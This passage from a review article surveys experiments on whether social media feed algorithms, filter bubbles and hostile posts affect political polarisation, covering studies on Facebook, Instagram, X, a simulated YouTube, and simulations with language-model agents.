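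However, Meta altered the normal algorithm during the experiment, which ran from 24 September to 23 December 2020. It made 63 emergency changes to Facebook's feed, known as "break-glass" measures, to limit false claims of voter fraud. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that the 2023 article had not reported these changes. Using other data from Meta, they estimated that untrustworthy outlets' share of news views fell by about 24% from election day until early March. Some of the algorithm's apparent advantage over the chronological feed may therefore have come from temporary measures.

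A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Guess and colleagues found 40.9% less untrustworthy content in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one, or about 59 posts for every 100. If the measures had cut the algorithmic figure by 24% throughout the experiment and left the chronological feed unchanged, the algorithm without them would have shown about 78 (59/0.76). It would still have reduced untrustworthy content, but by about 22% instead of 41%.

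The true correction could be larger or smaller. The first six weeks of the experiment came before the election, and the two teams defined untrustworthy content differently. A surge of false claims after the election may also have hidden part of the measures' effect.

*Science*, which had published the original article, printed the criticism with an editorial and a reply from the original researchers, Courthouse News reported. Meta had paid for the research and supplied 12 of its co-authors, but had no right to approve the article before publication, according to University College Dublin, where one of the critics works. Guess and colleagues had acknowledged that a different ranking system might have produced different results, but readers could not have known that the system had changed during the study. Platforms do not register changes to their algorithms, so the same thing could happen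 in any similar experiment.

The dispute affects the findings about content more than those about attitudes. In July 2026, researchers from the same collaboration with Meta published an experiment that removed posts by sources that repeatedly spread falsehoods and found no measurable change in beliefs, according to UTS's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026). If that finding is right, a somewhat different amount of such content in 2020 would probably not have changed attitudes either. The UTS article, written by a misinformation researcher, warns that platforms may use the new study to clear themselves of blame.

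### Switching the algorithm on

Removing an algorithm after years of use doesn't necessarily undo the effects of introducing it, because people can keep the connections they made through it. Almost everyone on Facebook in 2020 had already used ranked feeds for years, so Guess and colleagues could measure only what happened when the ranking stopped.

On X, researchers could test the effects of turning the algorithm on as well as off, because users could choose between an algorithmic "For you" tab and a chronological "Following" tab. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) recruited active American users in the summer of 2023 without the company's help. About a quarter of the 4,965 people who completed the study had been using the chronological feed, and the rest the algorithmic one. The researchers randomly assigned everyone to one feed or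 the other, paid them to stay on it, and surveyed them again after about seven weeks.

Of the four groups in the table, the first two began on the chronological feed and the last two on the algorithmic feed.

| View or behaviour after seven weeks | Stayed chronological | Switched on | Stayed algorithmic | Switched off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average share of chosen priorities that are typically Republican, such as immigration and crime | 38% | 43% | 43% | 44% |
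| Considers the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | 20% | 25% | 23% | 22% |
| Does not view Ukraine's President Zelensky positively | 33% | 41% | 41% | 40% |
| Follows at least one conservative account | 8% | 12% | 10% | 10% |

Switching the algorithm on moved people's views in a conservative direction on all three subjects. Across all questions on policy and current events, the average shift was 0.12 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 55th. Switching it off had no significant effect, although that comparison included three times as many people and could have detected a smaller change.

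Neither switch changed which party people identified with or their affective polarisation. The affective polarisation result agrees with those from Facebook and Instagram. However, in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) did change affective polarisation with a ranking they designed.

### What stays when the algorithm goes

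Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the accounts people follow. About 600 to 800 participants used a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts in each of their two feeds. Compared with the chronological feed, the algorithmic feed had 58% fewer posts by news organisations, 27% more posts by political activists, about 20% more conservative posts and 3% more liberal posts.

After switching the algorithm on, people began to follow more conservative activists, whose posts then appeared in their chronological feeds too. By the end of the experiment, those feeds contained 60% more posts by conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had stayed on the chronological setting throughout. People who switched the algorithm off kept following much the same accounts, so they still saw posts from people it may have introduced them to.

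If this explanation is right, a chronological feed shows what people chose after using an algorithmic feed, not what they would have chosen without one. Guess and colleagues found no political effects when they removed the ranking from Facebook and Instagram, but this would then be weak evidence that the ranking had never had any. However, the mechanism may be weaker on Facebook, where most ties in 2020 came from school, family and work, than on X, where people follow strangers much more readily.

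In the table, people who had switched the algorithm on held much the same views after seven weeks as those who had been using it all along, as we would expect if the effect appears fairly quickly and then lasts. But people had chosen their original feeds. Those on the chronological feed were slightly older, more often white and better educated, and used X more for news. Gauthier and colleagues found the same asymmetry after adjusting for such differences, but they could not adjust for traits they had not measured. For example, people who change a default setting may want more control over what they read, and may react differently when they lose it.

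A more direct test would start with people who had never used the algorithm, switch it on for a randomly chosen half, and later switch it off. If the algorithm changed their views and the change lasted after it was switched off, differences between the two kinds of user could not explain the result.

### A political push is not a filter bubble

X's algorithm raised the conservative share of political posts from 5.4% to 9.3% among Democrats and from 52.4% to 54.2% among Republicans and independents. This made Democrats' feeds slightly less one-sided. The filter bubble Pariser feared would have moved Democrats' and Republicans' feeds in opposite directions.

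The algorithm did act more like a filter bubble with activists, promoting those on the user's own side more strongly in both groups. The change in attitudes seems to have come almost entirely from Republicans and independents, although the sample was too small to compare the groups reliably. Most Democrats saw a few more conservative posts and kept their opinions.

The algorithm could push users towards conservative positions without anyone at X intending it. A study of Twitter's feed from 2016, long before Elon Musk bought the company, had found that the algorithm favoured right-wing content. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), the computer scientist Walter Quattrociocchi suggests that the shift is a by-product of ranking for attention. If conservative posts attract the most engagement, the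 algorithm will spread them further, and the same formula could favour the left in another country or another year.

For most participants, Gauthier and colleagues had to rely on self-reports of which feed they used. About 85% said they had kept to the assigned feed always or most of the time, and among those with the browser extension, the researchers confirmed that 89% were on their assigned feed. Some people in each group therefore used the wrong feed, which would tend to make the measured effects too small. However, everyone in the study was an active user, and the effects are probably smaller for people who open X only occasionally.

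The experiment also covered only X during the summer of 2023, when the Trump investigations and the war in Ukraine dominated American politics. X has since rebuilt its ranking algorithm, so the feed that moved people to the right no longer exists in the same form.

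## Whether narrower exposure changes political attitudes

People worry about one-sided feeds mainly because they might change political attitudes. In the usual account, someone sees mostly posts that praise their own party's tax plan, grows surer that the plan is right, and comes to think that anyone who opposes it is foolish or selfish. This process could stop at any stage. People may scroll past the posts, read them without becoming surer, or become surer without disliking those who disagree.

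Surveys can't show how much narrower exposure changes political attitudes, because people with strong views also seek out content they agree with, so researchers rely on experiments. They usually report the effects in standard deviations, which measure how much people differ from one another. *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that affective polarisation in the United States has grown by an average of 0.021 standard deviations a year since 1978. At that rate, an effect of 0.1 standard deviations would equal about five years of growth.

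### Fewer like-minded posts on Facebook

In the summer of 2020, the median American Facebook user got 50.4% of their feed from like-minded friends, pages and groups, and 14.7% from sources on the other political side, according to Nyhan and colleagues. About one user in five got more than 75% from like-minded sources. These figures are based on the politics of the source rather than the content of the post, so a conservative cousin's holiday photos count as like-minded content in a conservative user's feed. Political posts made up only 6.9% of what the median user saw, and news 6.7%.

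Nyhan and colleagues then ran an experiment with 23,377 users from 24 September to 23 December 2020. Facebook moved all posts from like-minded sources lower in the feeds of a randomly chosen half of the users.

| Source of posts in the feed | Normal feed | Feed with fewer like-minded posts |
|---|---|---|
| Like-minded | 53.7% | 36.2% |
| Other political side | 20.7% | 27.9% |
| Neither | 25.6% | 35.9% |

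More than half of the space went to sources that leaned neither way. Participants also saw less uncivil language and fewer posts from sources that repeatedly spread misinformation. They engaged less with like-minded sources overall but were more likely to engage with each like-minded post they saw.

Participants' attitudes did not measurably change. Post-election surveys covered eight measures, including affective polarisation, ideological extremity and belief in false claims. Seven of the eight estimates were within 0.03 standard deviations of zero, and the researchers could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more on all eight. The eighth estimate, 0.056, was less precise and suggested slightly more partisan voting, the opposite of what critics of echo chambers would expect. Nyhan and colleagues also looked for effects in subgroups, such as people with extreme views or little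 political knowledge. None of their 272 estimates was significant after they corrected for the number of tests.

One possible reason is that political content changed little. Participants with the altered feed saw an average of 92 like-minded posts a day instead of 143. If about 7% of the missing posts were political, they missed three or four political posts a day from their own side. Their other sources, such as television, friends and other websites, stayed the same.

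Nyhan and colleagues also point out that they reduced like-minded content because increasing it might have harmed people. Seeing more of it could polarise people even if seeing less does not make them less polarised.

### A slanted version of YouTube

Outside researchers can't alter YouTube's algorithm, so Liu, Hu and colleagues built an imitation of the site for their 2025 paper, *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*. They filled it with real videos about gun control or the minimum wage and drew on YouTube's own suggestions. They recruited 8,883 Americans across four experiments, 7,851 of them for the first three. In those three, they analysed 6,044 people after excluding repeat participants and those who did not engage with the site.

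In these three experiments, people watched a first video and then chose up to four more, each from a list of four suggestions. On the slanted version of the site, three of the four suggestions took the same side as the video just watched, compared with two on the balanced version. Liberals and conservatives started with a video from their own side, while moderates started with one from a randomly chosen side. Sessions lasted 23 minutes on average. Participants answered questions about the issue a week beforehand and immediately afterwards.

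The slanted version changed opinions in only two cases, both in the second minimum-wage experiment. On a scale from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative), it made conservatives 0.03 more conservative than the balanced version did, and moderates who had started with a conservative video 0.05 more conservative. Liu and colleagues could reliably have detected effects of 0.02 to 0.04, depending on the experiment, but found no consistent effect on opinions or affective polarisation.

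However, the two versions produced fairly similar viewing. Slanted suggestions raised the share of videos that people chose from their own side by 6 percentage points among liberals and 12 among conservatives. Each person made four choices, so the difference was about a quarter to half a video per person. The experiment shows that a moderate slant does little in one sitting, but it did not cut anyone off from opposing views.

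The first video mattered more. Moderates on the slanted version who started with a conservative video ended up slightly more conservative than those who started with a liberal one. In the fourth experiment, where participants could not choose their videos, moderates moved towards the side they were shown. Liu and colleagues found no sign that they moved further when the videos grew more extreme than when they stayed at the same level. One-sided videos can evidently persuade moderates, at least for long enough to affect a survey taken straight afterwards.

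The researchers also defended the length of their sessions. In comparable experiments published in the same journal over ten years, people saw the material for a median of 101 seconds, and many of those experiments still found strong effects. This is a good answer to anyone who expects one video to radicalise viewers, but it doesn't address concerns about five years of daily viewing.

### Hearing from the other side

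If agreeable content hardens opinions, content from the other side should soften them. Bail, Argyle and colleagues tested this on Twitter in October 2017 (*Exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarization*, 2018). They surveyed 901 Democrats and 751 Republicans who used the site at least three times a week. They offered a randomly chosen group $11 to follow an automated account for a month, without saying what it would post. Each day the account reposted 24 messages from politicians, commentators, media organisations and campaign groups on the other side. Participants could earn up to $18 more by answering weekly questions about the messages.

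Republicans who received the offer became 0.12 points more conservative on a seven-point scale, or about 0.11 standard deviations. Democrats became 0.02 points more liberal, a shift that could easily be due to chance. For Republicans who answered every weekly question correctly, the estimated shift was 0.60 points. But there were only 53 of them, and the estimate comes from attributing the whole group's shift to them, so it isn't separate evidence.

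Bail and colleagues warned against treating this experiment as proof that opposing views backfire, though writers often cite it that way. They did not know why Republicans' views had shifted. The accounts belonged to prominent political figures and organisations, who tend to be more polarised than ordinary voters, and participants may have reacted to seeing more politics of any kind. The effect also doesn't seem to be general. *Exposure to Extremely Partisan News from the Other Political Side* (2022) reports that backfiring was rare in an experiment with much more extreme material.

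A larger experiment on Facebook found that seeing news from the other side made people feel less negative toward the opposing party. In early 2018, Levy (2021) recruited 37,494 American users for *Social Media, News Consumption, and Polarization*. At the end of a survey, a random third were offered up to four liberal outlets to follow, such as MSNBC, and another third were offered up to four conservative ones, such as Fox News. The rest received no offer. Nobody was paid to follow an outlet, but about half of those offered outlets followed at least one.

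People offered outlets from the other side visited those outlets' websites about three times in the next two weeks, compared with 1.7 times for people who received no offer. After about two months, 17,635 participants completed a second survey. The table compares people offered outlets from the other side with people offered outlets from their own side.

| Measure | Everyone who received an offer | People who followed an outlet because of it |
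|---|---|---|
| Affective polarisation | −0.03 standard deviations | −0.06 standard deviations |
| Gap in warmth between the two parties, on a 100-point scale | −0.58 points | −0.96 points |

By comparison, the gap in warmth grew by 4 to 11 points from 1996 to 2016, depending on the surveys used. The slant of the outlets had no detectable effect on political opinions, changing them by an estimated 0.005 standard deviations.

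Levy found that people's feelings about the other side can change while their opinions stay the same, whereas the usual account is that dislike follows from firmer opinions. The largest effect was on whether people found it difficult to see things from each party's point of view. Levy suggests that participants learned why their opponents held certain positions without finding the reasons persuasive. For example, someone might still want a higher minimum wage after reading an article about a struggling café, but no longer think that only greedy people oppose an increase.

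The experiment provides less certain evidence about whether opposing news softened feelings or agreeable news hardened them. Levy had to compare each group with people who had received no offer, and those people were more likely to complete the second survey. Most of the difference seemed to come from opposing news. But after allowing for the worst bias that the missing answers could have caused, Levy could not rule out that opposing news had no effect.

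Facebook also showed people fewer posts from the outlets they chose to follow if those outlets were from the opposing side. Among participants whose feeds were recorded by a browser extension, those offered outlets from their own side saw 64 extra posts from them in two weeks, compared with 31 for those offered opposing outlets. The algorithm accounted for the largest part of this gap, but participants offered opposing outlets also followed fewer of them and may have used Facebook less afterwards.

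Levy estimated that a feed with equal amounts of news from each side would narrow the gap in warmth by almost 4 points. However, few people read such balanced news anywhere. A feed only as mixed as the news people read outside Facebook would narrow the gap by 0.2 to 0.6 points. On these estimates, Facebook's feed contributes only slightly to partisan dislike.

The results on Twitter and Facebook may differ because different kinds of people read the other side. A conservative who can't stand MSNBC would have ignored the offer to follow it on Facebook. On Twitter, the same person might have taken the money without knowing what they would be shown, and spent a month getting annoyed. News outlets may also provoke less anger than politicians and campaigners do. If so, a platform that offers people opposing sources could soften feelings somewhat, while one that forces opposing politicians into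 everyone's feed could make them worse.

### Leaving the platform

Several teams have paid people to stop using Facebook. In the largest experiment, Allcott and colleagues recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users before the 2020 election. They paid 27% of them $150 to deactivate their accounts for six weeks and the rest $25 to deactivate for one week. The comparison therefore measures the effect of five extra weeks away.

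*Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being* (Arceneaux, Foucault and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar experiment run during France's 2022 presidential election and compares its results with those of the American study and two earlier ones.

| Experiment | Participants | Time away | Effect of leaving on polarisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook, US midterm elections, 2018 | 2,897 | A month | Opinions 0.10 standard deviations less polarised; feelings 0.06 less, not significant |
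| Facebook, Bosnia and Herzegovina, 2019 | 556 | A week | Feelings towards other ethnic groups more polarised |
| Facebook, US presidential election, 2020 | 19,857 | Six weeks | Feelings 0.03 less polarised, not significant; no significant change in opinions |
| Instagram, US presidential election, 2020 | 15,585 | Six weeks | Feelings 0.03 less polarised, not significant; no significant change in opinions |
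| Facebook, French presidential election, 2022 | 2,246 | About three weeks | Near zero for parties, ideological groups and immigrants |

Arceneaux and colleagues combined the studies and found an average effect on polarisation of about zero. Allcott and colleagues suggest that their results differed from those of 2018 either because other sources are full of politics during a presidential election or because the questions in the two studies covered different issues.

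The Bosnian experiment took place around the anniversary of the Srebrenica genocide. The researchers suspected that people who stayed on Facebook saw members of other ethnic groups express remorse, while those who left talked mostly with their own group. Leaving a platform can therefore narrow someone's contacts if their feed was more mixed than their neighbourhood.

Those who were paid to leave for six weeks in 2020 cut the number of days they used the platform by about 83%, so the lack of an effect on polarisation wasn't because people ignored the instructions. The experiment was also long enough to change what people knew and did. The Facebook group scored 0.098 standard deviations lower on knowledge of recent news, and both groups took less part in politics, mainly because they posted about it and signed petitions online less often.

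Experiments in which people leave Facebook don't isolate the effect of narrower exposure, because participants lose agreeable articles, opposing articles, insults from strangers and family photos all at once. If some of these bring people closer to the other side and others push them away, the effects could cancel out.

*The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2026) describes a more selective experiment with 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users. For six weeks before the 2020 election, the researchers removed only political adverts for some of these users. Parties aimed most presidential adverts at their own supporters, so this removed a good deal of one-sided content. Again, the researchers found no detectable effect on polarisation.

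### What a null result leaves open

Slow effects are the hardest to rule out. Suppose one-sided feeds add 0.02 standard deviations a year to affective polarisation, roughly as much as it has grown in an average year since 1978. This is an upper estimate, since the growth began long before Facebook existed and feeds can't have caused all of it. In three months they would add 0.005. Nyhan and colleagues calculated that the smallest change they could detect in their participants' affective polarisation was about 0.019, nearly four times as large. To detect the smaller effect, they would have needed about 14 times as many people, or some 340,000, because the smallest detectable effect shrinks only with the square root of the number of participants. Yet after ten years the same effect would have grown to 0.2 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the 50th percentile to the 58th.

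The results may also depend on participants' ages and habits. The 2020 Facebook experiments recruited adults who already used the platform, many of whom had probably supported the same party for years. A fifteen-year-old forming their first political opinions might respond differently. Nyhan and colleagues found no difference in effect by age or by how long people had been on Facebook, which counts a little against this idea. But we can learn little about teenagers by comparing 25-year-olds with 60-year-olds. Only an experiment with new users could show how a feed affects people from the start, since the experiment on X suggested that switching an algorithm off may not undo its effects.

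Each experiment also changed the feeds of only a few thousand people in a country of more than 300 million. A woman who leaves Facebook for six weeks still has dinner with a brother who spends his evenings there, and her newspaper still covers whatever is spreading online. Comparing the two groups doesn't capture these influences or changes in what creators post. Allcott and colleagues note that removing a platform for everyone could also change how people get information and what news organisations cover. Nobody knows whether this would reduce or increase polarisation.

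An average can also hide a strong effect on a few people. If 1% of participants became more polarised by a full standard deviation and nobody else changed, the average would rise by only 0.01 standard deviations. Researchers can look for such people only if they know which characteristics to check. Liu and colleagues checked age, education, political interest and YouTube use, and found that none of these groups responded more strongly, but they could not rule out a small, highly susceptible group.

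### How far repeated nulls should change our minds

These limits apply to almost any experiment, so they don't justify dismissing every result. Researchers have reduced like-minded posts, shown people slanted video recommendations, removed political adverts, replaced algorithmic feeds with chronological ones, and paid people to leave social media platforms. If narrow feeds had strong effects within weeks, at least some of these changes should have clearly shifted polarisation.

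We can estimate how much the null results should lower confidence in a strong short-term effect. Suppose someone thinks narrow feeds are equally likely to have such an effect or none. Suppose also that an experiment has an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it exists and a 5% chance of a false alarm if it does not. A null result is therefore 20% likely if the effect exists and 95% likely if it does not. After one null result, the person's estimate of the chance of a strong effect should fall from 50% to 0.20/(0.20 + 0.95), or about 17%. After a second independent null result, it should fall to about 4%.

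The 2020 experiments in the United States on like-minded sources, chronological feeds, adverts and deactivation are not fully independent, because they all took place around the same unusual election and in the same collaboration with Meta. If that election had fixed everyone's opinions in advance, all four would have missed an effect that exists in calmer times. The French experiment and the one on a YouTube-like site don't share this weakness, so they are more valuable than one would expect from their smaller samples.

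If narrower exposure changes political attitudes by only 0.02 standard deviations a year, a three-month experiment would almost certainly miss the effect. A null result is therefore nearly as likely if the effect exists as if it does not, and even a hundred null results would be little evidence against it.

In 2018 Zeynep Tufekci wrote that YouTube might be "one of the most powerful radicalizing instruments of the 21st century". Liu and colleagues argue that if this were true, people who saw mostly videos in favour of gun rights should have become substantially more supportive of gun rights. Tufekci was describing repeated use, not a single session, and YouTube has since changed its algorithm. Still, people who respond to each null result by proposing a slower or smaller effect are defending a different claim from the one that alarmed the public.

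Researchers have probably moved towards this view. *A systematic review of worldwide causal and correlational evidence on digital media* (2022) found that causal studies had mostly linked digital media to greater polarisation, with Levy's experiment among the exceptions. The review appeared before the results of the large 2020 experiments, and it covered internet and social media use in general, which can polarise people without narrowing what they see. For instance, changing how hostile posts are, as Piccardi and colleagues did, is different from changing which side they come from.

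## Division without isolation: hostility and partisan sorting

The experiments on like-minded sources and chronological feeds changed whose posts people saw, but not how they felt about the other party. One possible reason is that isolation was never the main problem. According to a rival theory, platforms divide people by connecting them with many more people across the country than they would otherwise meet, often on hostile terms.

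Petter Törnberg of the University of Amsterdam gave the best-known version of this account in *How digital media drive affective polarization through partisan sorting* (2022). Partisan sorting is the process by which people's identities, tastes and opinions line up with their party, so that people who differ on one of these tend to differ on the others too.

### Why it matters that differences coincide

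In a hypothetical town, half the people vote for each of two parties. Half the town also goes to church, half follows football and half owns a dog. If these habits are unrelated to party and to one another, two people who vote differently have a 7 in 8 chance of being alike in at least one of them. If all three habits line up perfectly with party, the chance is zero, even though the town is as evenly split on each habit as before and nobody has adopted a more extreme view.

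Törnberg takes the idea from the sociologist Lewis Coser, who argued in the 1950s that a stable society needs conflicts that cut across one another, so that opponents in one dispute are allies in the next. *Unpacking polarization* similarly argues that political antagonism doesn't have to destabilise a democracy as long as it doesn't always divide people into the same camps.

American parties have become more sorted in this sense. Mason (2016), in *A Cross-Cutting Calm*, argues that Democrats and Republicans dislike each other more because they increasingly live in different kinds of places, practise different religions and belong to different classes. Others put more weight on the sorting of opinions by party. *The Rise of Affective Polarization* points out that past research lacked comparable measures of both kinds of sorting over time, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed to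 the dislike.

### Törnberg's model

The model adapts the political scientist Robert Axelrod's simulation of how culture spreads. Each simulated person has tastes and opinions that can change. People mostly interact with others like themselves and copy a taste or opinion from them. Contact therefore always makes two people more alike, and nobody reacts against anyone else.

Komuro (2025), in *The impact of digital media-driven affective polarisation on epidemic dynamics*, sets out the rules of a close adaptation, which adds the spread of a disease. It has 1,000 people in two parties, and nobody changes party. Each person holds a position on five subjects, one of which is awareness of the disease. At each step, one person considers a set of possible contacts, some of them neighbours and the rest from anywhere in the population. The share from anywhere represents the influence of digital media.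 The person's chance of choosing a given contact is proportional to their similarity raised to the power of 32:

similarity = (2 if they share a party + number of shared positions) / 7

The University of Amsterdam's *Social media polarize politics for a different reason than you might think* (2022) illustrates Törnberg's argument with a Mississippi Republican, who may have more in common with a Mississippi Democrat than with a Texas Republican. If this person shares four positions with a Democratic neighbour and one with the Texan, the similarities are 4/7 and 3/7, and the Republican is (4/3)³², or about 10,000, times as likely to choose the neighbour. The Republican then adopts the neighbour's position on the one issue where they differ, and the two agree on everything except party.

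Now suppose that, before this happens, the Republican goes online and finds a fellow Republican in Ohio who shares three positions. Their similarity is 5/7, which makes the Ohioan about 1,260 times as likely to be chosen as the Democrat. The Republican therefore adopts the next position from the Ohioan, and it may well replace one that the neighbours shared. As this happens across the country, local mixtures disappear and each party settles on its own package of positions.

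Polarisation in the model is the average agreement between members of the same party minus the average agreement between members of different parties. If two Republicans agree on 80% of subjects on average, and a Republican and a Democrat on 30%, polarisation is 0.5. Komuro ran 100 simulations at each of 51 levels of distant contact. Above a threshold, increasing distant contact increased polarisation, as Törnberg had found.

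The result depends on a strong preference for similar people. With a power of 32, once the parties begin to differ, people copy almost entirely from their own side, which is close to an echo chamber. The main difference from the usual account is that people start in mixed neighbourhoods and then replace their neighbours with distant allies, much as they do in Rosenblat and Mobius's model.

The model also contains no hostility, although Törnberg said in an interview for *Model Suggests Digital Media Contributing to “Maelstrom” of Societal Division* (Hendrix, 2022) that platforms throw people into conflict with the other side. The model's measure of polarisation counts shared positions, and the link from sorted positions to dislike comes from other research, such as Mason's. The claim that wider contact sorts people therefore needs separate evidence from the claim that hostile contact makes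 them dislike one another.

In *What Contributes to Affective Polarization in Networked Online Environments?*, Vedam, Mukerjee and Bhattacharya (2025) object that the model leaves out partisan news, political elites and people's different reactions to each side's news. In their own simulation, an evenly mixed public became more divided because news spread more widely through it. When elites mostly came from one party, less news crossed between the parties and hostility grew more slowly. This fits Törnberg's view that mixing can divide people, though the cause is different.

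### Was local life ever mixed?

Törnberg told the university that "we just aren't finding any echo chambers" and that people meet more political opponents online than offline. Brown and colleagues' comparison of Twitter with neighbourhoods supports the claim about meeting opponents, but the claim about echo chambers goes too far, given how segregated political news on Facebook looks when researchers classify it by link.

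The evidence on neighbourhoods also fits the model poorly. Komuro's version scatters the two parties at random, so everyone starts with plenty of neighbours from the other side. But Brown and colleagues' results suggest that many people already live among their own party, which leaves less local mixing to undo. *Physical partisan proximity outweighs online ties in predicting US voting outcomes* suggests that neighbourhoods still matter more than online contacts, at least for voting.

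The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy (2023) finds some support for Törnberg's argument in Bail and colleagues' experiment with opposing views on Twitter, but Levy's experiment with opposing news on Facebook suggests the opposite. The tone of the opposing material may explain the difference.

### Hostile posts on X

Piccardi and colleagues tested the effect of tone directly in the summer of 2024. The 1,256 people who completed the study were Democrats or Republicans who used X on a computer and regularly saw political posts. A browser extension intercepted their "For you" feeds, and a language model checked each political post for eight features, including animosity towards the other party, support for political violence and opposition to cooperation between the parties. Posts with at least four of the eight counted as hostile and made up about a tenth of an ordinary feed.

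After three days without changes, the researchers altered the feeds for a week. In one experiment, with 727 people, they moved hostile posts far down the feeds of a randomly chosen group. In the other, with 529 people, they added hostile posts. The table compares each group with people whose feeds the researchers did not alter, and gives 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Measure | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
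|---|---|---|
| Exposure to hostile posts | −91% | +23% |
| Warmth towards the other party the day after, out of 100 | +2.11 (0.15 to 4.06) | −2.48 (−4.79 to −0.17) |
| Warmth towards the other party while scrolling, out of 100 | +3.24 (1.21 to 5.27) | −2.56 (−4.53 to −0.59) |
| Anger while scrolling, out of 100 | −5.05 (−7.68 to −2.42) | +5.13 (2.05 to 8.22) |

Piccardi and colleagues estimate that a change of about two points equals three years of growth in American affective polarisation. The intervals for the final survey come close to zero, but the two experiments gave matching results in opposite directions, so the effect is less likely to be due to chance. The changes in anger had faded by the final survey. That survey was a day after the feeds returned to normal, so only longer re-ranking trials can show whether the change in warmth lasts.

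These results support the claim about hostility better than the claim about contact. The posts the researchers added matched participants' own politics, so a Democrat would have seen more attacks on Republicans, as in an angry echo chamber. The other experiment moved down all hostile posts from both sides, so it can't show which side's posts were responsible.

X's ranking seems to put more such posts in people's feeds. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) compared the first ten posts that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each of 806 users in February 2023 with the first ten from a chronological feed. The users answered questions about each post, with the two lists mixed together. The algorithm favoured emotional posts and posts hostile to the other political side, which users said made them feel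 worse about that side.

Gauthier and colleagues found no increase in affective polarisation after seven weeks with X's ranking algorithm switched on. Ranking should increase polarisation if it adds hostile posts and those posts make people feel colder towards the other side. At least one of these effects may therefore be weaker in ordinary use than in the experiments. The reason hostile posts do well is also unclear. Piccardi and colleagues found that political posts drew more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts drew no more than moderate ones, so an algorithm could spread hostility just by favouring politics.

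### Provocation instead of agreement

For *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, published in August 2026, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues surveyed 715 X users about 19 basic values, from humility to hedonism. They then scored the posts in each user's "For you" and "Following" feeds for the same values. According to Stanford University's *How 'For You' feeds amplify outrage* (2026), the algorithm was more likely to promote posts that conflicted with a user's values than posts that matched them.

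This is the opposite of what a filter bubble should do. Epstein and colleagues think it happened because users responded more to posts they disagreed with, and the software counted every response as interest. Someone who values tolerance might reply angrily to a post about deporting immigrants and then receive more posts like it. The weight X gives to replies would strengthen this loop.

Democrats saw more provocative posts than Republicans did, for reasons that remain unclear, according to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026). The A.V. Club's *X's algorithm effectively ragebaits Democrats* suggests that Democrats' own behaviour on the site is part of the reason. The kinds of posts the algorithm promotes may also be part of it. The researchers wrote in Stuff that it was most likely to promote posts about upholding tradition, following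 rules and keeping society safe. If it did this for everyone, the feed would probably suit Democrats less on average, even if they never replied to anything. This would also fit the conservative push that Gauthier and colleagues measured.

TikTok may have done something similar during the 2024 election. *TikTok disproportionately served anti-Democratic videos during the 2024 election, study finds* (Dolan, 2026) describes research in which the app showed conservative and anti-Democratic videos more often than liberal ones, whatever a user's initial political interests.

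Both findings show that a personalised feed can give people plenty of material from the other side and still be a poor introduction to it, though neither shows that provocative posts changed anyone's feelings.

### A divided network of simulated users

If people divide themselves wherever they can follow and repost one another, changing the ranking may not help much. Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Can We Fix Social Media?*, tested this by simulating 500 users with the language model GPT-4o-mini. Each user had a profile, including age, income, religion and party, based on a respondent to a large American election survey. Over 10,000 steps, users wrote posts about news stories, reposted others' posts and chose whom to follow. Each feed showed ten posts, five from followed accounts and five popular ones from strangers.

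The users soon formed partisan communities. The EI index, which compares ties between groups with ties within them, averaged −0.84, so about 92% of ties were within groups. The top 10% of users had 75–80% of all followers. Strongly partisan users attracted slightly more followers (correlation 0.11).

Larooij and Törnberg then tried six remedies, in more extreme forms than a real company would accept.

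| Change to the platform | Result |
|---|---|
| Show strangers' posts in chronological order | Attention spread much more evenly, but partisan users gained a larger advantage and parties stayed as separate |
| Favour posts with few reposts | Attention spread somewhat more evenly, with no measurable change in separation |
| Favour posts from the other party | Little change |
| Favour posts that show empathy and reasoning | Ties within groups fell from 92% to 87% and partisan users lost much of their advantage, but attention became more concentrated |
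| Hide follower and repost counts | Users followed and reposted slightly more, with little other change |
| Hide biographies | Little change |

Larooij and Törnberg say that the divisions formed without recommendation algorithms, although the basic version did use a simple form of ranking when it chose strangers' posts by popularity. The chronological version is better evidence for their claim, because it removed that ranking and the parties remained just as separate. Larooij and Törnberg blame a cycle in which people repost what moves them, their followers discover new accounts through those reposts, and the followers then see more posts of the same kind from those accounts.

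The most serious objection is that the simulated users may be caricatures. Language models are trained on many descriptions of Republicans and Democrats. If a simulated Republican follows every Republican it sees, the network will split because of a stereotype. Real people seem less partisan in choosing whom to follow. The Twitter users whom Mosleh and colleagues tested were about three times as likely to follow back someone from their own party as someone from the other. If they saw both parties equally often, 75% of the accounts they followed would be from their own side, compared with 92% in the simulation. Reposts could explain some of the difference by filling feeds with one side's posts, but exaggerated partisanship could explain it too.

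Larooij and Törnberg acknowledge the risk of built-in bias and call their findings a starting point. They got similar divisions when they repeated the basic simulation with Llama and DeepSeek models, so a quirk of GPT-4o-mini is unlikely to be the cause. But all three models were trained on large amounts of human writing and may reproduce its stereotypes. No independent team seems to have replicated the study.

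A better check would be to run the simulation on a question researchers have already answered with people. If simulated users also grew about two points warmer when hostile posts disappeared, and did not change when like-minded posts became rarer, there would be more reason to trust their response to untested remedies. *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026) proposes a more modest use of simulations, comparing possible remedies cheaply before anyone tries them on people.

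### Groups that tip

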